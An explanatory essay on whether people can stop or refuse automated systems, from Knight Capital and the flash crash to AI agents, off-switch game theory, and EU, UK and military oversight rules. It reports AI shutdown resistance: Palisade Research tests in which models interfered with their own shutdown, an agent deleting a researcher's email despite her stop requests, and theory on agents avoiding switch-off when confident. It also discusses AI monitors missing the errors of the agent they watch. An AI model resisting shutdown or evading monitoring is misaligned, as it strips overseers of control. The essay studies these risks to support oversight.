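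In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused an on-off setting that had once activated an old function, which was still on the eighth server. That function was supposed to stop when it had filled a customer's order, but an earlier change had disconnected the counter that tracked how much of the order had been filled. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders and did not stop. Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and ultimately lost over $460 million.

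Knight's staff had a chance to refuse well before the first bad trade. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that named the router and the old function. Anyone who read the first email would have had almost an hour and a half to act before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up when the market opened. The account holding them mixed trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the positions came from. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, raised no alarms and became inaccurate under heavy trading.

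That account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight accumulated unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they built up at a steady rate, they passed the limit in less than a second. An automatic block at that point would have kept the loss small, although it might also have interrupted ordinary trading.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect it. Its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running the faulty function too.

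The engineers could have disconnected the router without knowing why it was malfunctioning, though they needed to know that to repair it. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading. A rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards would have removed the slowest part of the response. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in a settlement, the agency's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

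### A pause that nobody has to order

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. A futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index fell 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010) of CME Group, which runs the exchange. That was too fast for anyone to step in. The exchange's software detected the fall and automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price then rose more than 40 points in three minutes, CME Group reported.

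A pause like this creates a refusal window where there wasn't one. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders before the next trade. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with leading to the wider market's recovery. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and a single event can't show what would have happened without it. But the timing fits its account, since selling pressure eased and prices stabilised after the pause, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the final report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC.

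The pause didn't stop a fund manager's algorithm that was behind much of the selling. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and kept selling until 2:51, more than five minutes after trading resumed. The exchange could interrupt all trading in the contract without the fund manager's cooperation and without knowing which program was responsible. A bank could do the same for the head of accounts by holding all the agent's payments when their total jumps.

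The five-second pause was useful because traders and their software were already watching the market. The head of accounts needs 80 seconds to notice, check and stop a payment, so a five-second pause would be too short for her unless payments stayed on hold until she released them.

Companies can also let an AI monitor trigger the pause, but the monitor may miss the same errors as the agent. A fixed limit on payments doesn't have this problem. To measure the overlap, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes dividing the share of the agent's own errors that the monitor misses by the share it misses of errors planted by testers. If it misses 30 per cent of the agent's errors and 10 per cent of the planted ones, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the monitor and the agent fail independently.

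### What stopping an agent requires

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, was the safety researcher whose agent deleted her email. The agent was OpenClaw, which is open-source, runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. In posts on X in February 2026, Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini, which hosted the agent.

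By her account, the same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the software had to condense the agent's conversation history to make room. Her instruction to ask before acting was lost in the process. She called it a rookie mistake. Anthropic warns that auto mode can lose instructions in the same way. The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why she couldn't stop it from her phone. Her messages were requests that the agent could fail to act on, whereas ending the program at the computer didn't depend on the agent's response.

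If a head of accounts discovers that her agent is paying the wrong suppliers, even ending the program may not be enough to stop it, because much of what an agent can do depends on the software around the model. Zhu and Cai list credentials, retries and saved checkpoints among that software's parts, and they warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

| What she has to do | What can go wrong if she doesn't |
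|---|---|
| End the agent's program | It keeps working through its list |
| Revoke its credentials | Another service restarts the program, which logs in to the bank again |
| Cancel queued actions | The bank sends 12 payments it is already holding for noon |
| Reach the sub-agents | Two helper agents on another server go on preparing payments |
| Leave a safe state | The ledger shows invoices as paid when no money has left |

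She should probably revoke the credentials first, because that also blocks copies of the agent she doesn't know about. But some systems issue logins that can't be cancelled before they expire. If the agent makes one payment a minute and its login has an hour left, 60 more payments could go out after she tries to revoke it. She also needs her own access to the bank account to cancel the queued payments, since she can't use the agent's login once she has disabled it.

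Afterwards she has to check with the bank that no more payments are leaving, because the agent's screen may show "stopped" while a helper is still running. Before anyone restarts the agent, somebody has to find out which payments went through, or the agent may make them again.

### When stopping is dangerous

When an automated system stops, someone else has to take over, and they may not be ready. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of Sriwijaya Air flight 182, which crashed in Indonesia in 2021. The system that controls engine thrust malfunctioned, and for several minutes the pilots didn't monitor the engine instruments. Then the autopilot disengaged. By then, Htin writes, the crew had lost track of what the aircraft was doing and couldn't recover from the dive. A pilot who aborts a takeoff too late faces a similar danger, because the aircraft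 may run off the end of the runway.

A cautious organisation can also block actions it may need. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to obtain that permission, so the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war. He calls it lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for it to shoot down.

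An agent's designers have to decide what it should do when someone stops it, and the right choice depends on the task. If an agent is copying customer records to a new system, stopping halfway may leave some customers in both systems and others in neither, so it would be better to finish the current record, save its place and then stop. If the agent is sending those records to a stranger, it should stop immediately, even in the middle of a record. The person in charge therefore needs both an orderly stop and an immediate one, and has to know which to use.

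### Who may stop it, and at what cost

A military board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he hadn't terminated the engagement after the launch. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board judged with hindsight. The Washington Post reported that US Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

People can also get into trouble for stopping a system. Htin describes social workers who use software to predict risks to children. They are blamed for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, or for discrimination if they follow it and it discriminates. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company reached a civil settlement with her family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver had been watching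 a television programme. Htin doesn't deny that, but argues that people asked to watch a mostly reliable machine predictably lose attention.

Stopping a system can be in the organisation's interest but against the interest of the person who stops it. Suppose a broker loses $500,000 in business whenever somebody disconnects its router unnecessarily, and $50 million if somebody waits five minutes to disconnect it during a real fault. The broker should disconnect if the chance of a real fault is above 1 per cent. If the chance is 5 per cent, 19 out of 20 disconnections will be false alarms. An engineer who expects a reprimand for each false alarm will wait until she is nearly certain. At Knight, she would also have had no written rule to justify cutting off a system that carried at least 1 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares.

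A company can remove much of this conflict by naming the people who may stop the system, including someone on duty at night, and by setting rules in advance for when they may do so. For example, a rule might let them stop it over any payment to an unknown account. If someone follows the rule and the alarm turns out to be false, the company also has to treat the stop as a correct decision.

Ghanem argues that people should keep the last-resort authority to halt an AI-run system, because every check inside it may be compromised. He accepts that AI can do a great deal without people. In a 2025 competition with no human involvement, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws. His argument is about the final decision, so it doesn't rule out automatic stops that act sooner. Knight needed an automatic stop in the first second and a person with clear authority to halt the system during the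 45 minutes that followed.

Drills show whether the person with authority to refuse can use it. Patriot crews practised often, but investigators criticised their training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, according to Hawley's 2007 report. Crews could be good at the routine without having practised doubting the computer. The army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley found in 2017 that the army hadn't made the training much longer.

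Before the disaster, Knight had reviewed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but its reviewers didn't ask what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. A test can also cause a failure. Knight ran a disaster-recovery test one weekend in October 2011, and on Monday one of its trading desks kept quoting prices from the test data, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million.

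A useful drill for the head of accounts would introduce an unannounced fault into a test copy of the agent while her deputy is in charge. The company would measure how long he takes to notice the fault, find the right control and confirm with the test bank that payments have stopped. It should repeat the drill after software updates, which may add sub-agents that the old stop control doesn't reach.

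### Whether an agent has a reason to accept a stop

All of this assumes that the agent doesn't resist. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines when an agent would have an incentive to let a person switch it off. In the model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it. The robot's objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

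Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

If the robot waits for a human who always decides correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which is then worth 0. The expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot gains 2 points by waiting because she prevents the harm.

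Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The expected value of waiting becomes

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*

This is higher than 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. An agent that cared only about the expected result would wait for a fairly careful person and ignore a careless one.

Real people don't approve bad actions and refuse good ones equally often. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about 86 per cent of the dangerous commands. At that error rate, waiting for their decision would be better than acting at once only if they wrongly refused fewer than about 3 per cent of the good commands.

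The result assumes that the robot has the same goal as the human, that it estimates the probabilities correctly, that the switch works, and that waiting does not reduce the value. If delay reduced the value by 3 points, the robot should act at once even if the human never made a mistake.

Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the robot can lose its reason to accept a stop if its designers have made a mistake in its model of what people want. Using the same numbers, suppose the true chance of harm is still 10 per cent, but the robot puts it at 1 per cent, and the human errs 10 per cent of the time. Waiting is actually worth 7.9 and acting 7, but the robot estimates that waiting is worth about 8.9 and acting 9.7, so it acts. It ignores the human when it most needs correcting, because it is confident in a wrong estimate.

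In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber and colleagues (2024) studied cases in which an AI agent knows things the human doesn't. They found that even an agent helping a perfectly rational human should sometimes avoid being switched off, because she would be deciding without facts that the agent has. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the agent defer less. This is a reason to design off switches that don't depend on the agent's calculation of what is best.

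Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, takes that approach. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, because training may have given a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone noticing. Claude may object openly, but it should give this priority even when it is confident in its own judgement, whereas confidence leads the robot in the off-switch game to stop deferring to the human.

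Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants its models to behave, but developers still have to test whether models accept being stopped. Palisade Research, an American group that studies AI risks, reported in 2025 that several leading models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with their own shutdown in tests despite explicit instructions to allow it. In some conditions this happened in as many as 97 per cent of runs. Newer models have since replaced those two, so the figure can't be applied to the agents that companies use now. The tests also took place in artificial settings, and interference there doesn't show that a model wants to survive, since it may have put finishing the task first. Whatever the motive, the person trying to stop an agent is safer with a control that the agent can neither change nor ignore.

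## What laws and military policies require of the human

Hardly any law requires a company to give its head of accounts a working stop control for an AI agent that pays suppliers. The European Union's strictest AI rules cover uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and would not normally apply to an agent that only pays suppliers. Data-protection law covers decisions about people, so it doesn't apply to a limited company's invoices. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with AI used to assess individuals, and diplomats and armed forces have debated its use in selecting targets.

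What a rule guarantees depends on whether it requires that a person be able to refuse the particular action, that she be able to do so before the action takes effect, and that someone show she can.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants. Suppose a recruiter uses a system that ranks 600 applications and proposes 30 people to interview. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design must enable the recruiter to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

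| What Article 14 must enable | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that it handles career breaks badly |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training reminds her that she may defer to the ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 70 is a rank or a probability |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | She can interview somebody the system ranked 400th |
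| Intervene, or stop the system | A stop button brings it to a halt in a safe state |

Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The recruiter must be able to override an output "in any particular situation", so she can overrule a single rejection. But Article 14 does not require the system to wait for her decision before acting. The system could email all 570 unsuccessful applicants at once, and she could "reverse" one rejection the next day. The Act's requirements vary with the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, so a provider could argue that later correction is enough for a job application.

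The duty on automation bias is also modest. The recruiter must be able to remain aware that she may rely too much on the ranking, and a provider can probably achieve that with a warning and some training. Providers must test their systems and document the oversight measures, but for most listed uses, including recruitment, they assess their own compliance. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a provider that found recruiters caught only 14 per cent of planted errors would not have missed any stated threshold.

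The Act goes furthest on remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Here it requires an approval gate, so nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty. The Act's preamble also suggests that an automatic log of the two verifications may be sufficient. Such a log would show that two people confirmed the match, but not whether the second simply trusted the first.

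None of these duties applies yet. For recruitment and other listed uses, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that postponed them.

| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and biometric identification | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | From 2 August 2028 |
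| Systems in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | By 2 August 2030 |

An employer that installs screening software in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without these duties, as long as the software is never significantly redesigned. The European Union said it delayed the duties because technical standards and national supervision were not ready in time, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also removed machinery from the products that the AI Act regulates directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements, including human oversight, to the machinery rules by August 2028.

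### Whether Article 14 can work for agents

A recruiter can easily override a ranking because it has no effect until she uses it. An agent might search for candidates, write to them, book interviews and reject the rest. She can't reverse an email that an applicant has already read, even by stopping the agent in a "safe state".

The Future Society, an AI policy group, argued in *Ahead of the Curve* (2025) that the Act governs agents even though its drafters did not have them in mind. In its view, the company that makes the model, the one that builds the system and the one that uses it must each supply part of the oversight. Evidence like that of Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi raises doubts about this oversight. They found that agents weaken the attention and skill it depends on. If they are right, a provider could build every control in the table and the recruiter would still let most errors through.

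The requirements depend largely on how "appropriate and proportionate" is interpreted. Suppose the recruiter gives the agent written purposes, limits and triggers, like those Baum and colleagues propose, and reads its record every week. Under a generous interpretation, this would count as oversight suited to a fast, autonomous system. Under a stricter one, she would have to be able to override each output, so the agent would need to hold its rejections for a while. Only the stricter interpretation guarantees that someone can refuse. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying these requirements and could settle the question in them.

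A general-purpose office agent isn't high-risk merely because somebody could use it for recruitment. But under Article 25, an employer that uses it that way can become its provider and take on the duty to design it for oversight, which few employers could do with a commercial agent. The 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" among "other emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems.

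### Data protection and the token human

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already protects the applicants. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

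An employer might try to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "confirm" on each rejection. Under guidelines the EU's data-protection authorities revised in 2018, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and consider all the relevant data. Reviewing the 570 rejections at three minutes each would take the recruiter 28 and a half hours. If she clears them in ten minutes, at about one a second, the decisions are still solely automated in law.

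The guidelines also expect the company to record how much humans are involved and at what stage, and the GDPR requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance. This calls for more proof than a reviewer's job title, but a company can accurately describe a reviewer's powers without measuring how often she uses them well.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no remedy, since the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA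 wouldn't have been required to explain it.

After the SCHUFA ruling, a company can't rely on just having a human at the last step. But how often a loan officer agrees with the score doesn't show whether he examined the files, so a court would have to look at what information he had and how he used it.

If the employer's reviewer genuinely reviews the decision, it is no longer solely automated, and the applicant loses the right under Article 22 to demand human intervention later. This gives companies a reason to appoint genuine reviewers, but also to claim that token reviewers are genuine.

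### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

Britain has put the regulators' idea into statute. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The rewritten section on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) in the Data Protection Act applies the same test when the police and other law-enforcement bodies make decisions with adverse effects.

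The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and aren't retroactive, according to the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They also made automation easier. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces them, describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A British employer can now reject applicants automatically in more circumstances if it tells them about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health records.

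In March 2026 the ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* as draft guidance for consultation and said it would withdraw the old version once the new one was final. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, the ICO expects recruitment decisions to involve a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. This comes close to requiring a chance to refuse, but only for employers that want their decisions to fall outside the rules on automated decision-making.

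Many organisations don't meet that standard. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight. The ICO's May draft of its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

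### Why later intervention is not refusal

Suppose the system rejects an applicant on Monday. The employer interviews other people on Wednesday and fills the job on Friday. She asks for human intervention on the day she hears, and the reviewer replies three weeks later that the system misread her career break. That reply is on time under the GDPR, because an organisation normally has a month to respond to such a request. The reviewer can apologise, correct her record or invite her to apply again, but it is too late to interview her for that job.

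If he had held the same authority on Monday morning, he could have stopped the rejection before it went out, and she wouldn't have had to ask.

Intervening later can be as good as refusing if the employer keeps the decision open. For example, an employer could send a provisional rejection, wait ten days for objections and only then choose whom to interview, so that applicants who used their right to contest could still change the outcome. Neither the GDPR nor the UK statute has a general requirement for such a pause.

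### Human judgement in US weapons policy

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that serve only military purposes. The main American rule is the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also allows weapons that select and attack targets with no further human input once somebody activates them. An operator can override some of these weapons, but the directive doesn't require that for every weapon.

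An officer can therefore satisfy the standard by judging the target area, the weapon and the likely effects before launch, as in philosophical defences of prior limits. Under the directive, the weapon must, once launched, complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or seek further input from an operator. These limits protect people outside the intended area, but they don't enable anyone to call off a mistaken strike inside it.

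The directive is more demanding about proof. It calls for realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt, including some that defend a base against missiles under an operator's supervision, a role close to the one in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Because the directive is a policy and not a statute, the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval, though it must notify Congress of changes.

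In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government explained why it prefers "judgment" to "control". An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. The right level of human involvement also varies with the weapon, the mission and the surroundings, so a single rule would be too strict in some cases and too lax in others. The government also said that automated guidance can carry out a commander's intention more accurately than manual aiming, and so spare civilians.

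The example of an operator who acts by reflex shows that control is worth little without judgement, and the campaign group Article 36 had made much the same point against British policy. But the example doesn't show that judgement is enough on its own, because an officer who thought carefully at noon may have no way to act on what she learns at one o'clock.

AI companies and governments can disagree about who sets the limits. Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

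### The Red Cross's case for binding rules

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and those that target people. The treaty would limit the targets, location, duration and scale of use for all other autonomous weapons, and require effective supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation". That last provision is the closest any major proposal comes to requiring a refusal window.

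The ICRC gives its reasons in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the August session of the talks. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that autonomously attack people would not risk hitting the wounded or those trying to surrender. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

The ICRC would limit autonomous attacks on objects to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A tank stays a military target, but a civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a valid target when an officer chooses it and carry only civilians by the time the weapon reaches it. These proposals are also limits set in advance, so they would reduce how often someone needs to call off an attack but would not ensure that anyone could.

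Opponents of a treaty argue that the law of war already suffices, and it does contain something like a duty to refuse. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to which the United States isn't a party, requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. But neither can become apparent to a commander who receives no information from the weapon, and the protocol doesn't specify how closely she must monitor the attack.

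Treaty supporters also point out that the law of war binds states and individuals, not machines, and they fear a gap in accountability when a machine selects the target. ThePrint reported these concerns from a Reuters interview with Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an automatic transcript of the meeting.

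### What the draft text requires

Talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, its expert group adopted by consensus elements for a possible future instrument. The elements define a lethal autonomous weapon as one capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari, who quotes this definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), points out that a definition based on capability could cover sensors and software that merely might contribute to an attack.

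According to in den Bosch's summary in the United Nations transcript, the agreed text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and it specifies "how such control and human judgment is exercised".

The group's draft from the previous winter, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", where "human" describes both nouns. In the newer wording, "control and human judgement", it may describe only "judgement", which would leave room for software to do some of the controlling. Diplomats may not have intended a change in meaning, but they have argued over adjectives for a decade, so someone probably noticed the difference.

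Shortly before the group adopted the report, Turkey stated how it interpreted the text, according to another United Nations transcript. It understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised earlier, without requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Other states may read the text differently, but a government that accepts Turkey's interpretation could fire a weapon that nobody can call back and still consider itself in compliance.

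American and Russian diplomats reportedly removed a provision for human review of AI-selected targets from the text, according to International Business Times UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026). In the last 15 hours of talks, they also deleted a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way, according to Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026), which cites a report based on anonymous sources. Austria publicly confirmed that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, but it didn't name the delegations.

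The July draft had required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and the ICRC had called such requirements essential to meaningful control. The adopted version, as In den Bosch described it, requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is a lower standard for anyone who has to show that human control works, because a commander can understand that a weapon is unreliable. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

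### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST reported that the expert group has two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

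The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment. Even if all 98 support a treaty, any one party to the CCW can block consensus. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC, which in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) had urged states during the conference to preserve meaningful human control, regretted the result. Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it in another forum.

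For at least two years, whether anyone can stop a particular autonomous strike will depend mainly on national policy and the general law of war.

### Nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement isn't a treaty and sets up no inspections. The United States and China haven't accepted the same principle for other weapons.

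The following month, the US defence authorisation act made it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This policy describes an approval gate, but neither commitment specifies how much time a president must have or keeps AI out of the early-warning systems that would alert him to an attack. He could have the sole power to refuse but only a few minutes to use it, based on a warning he can't check.
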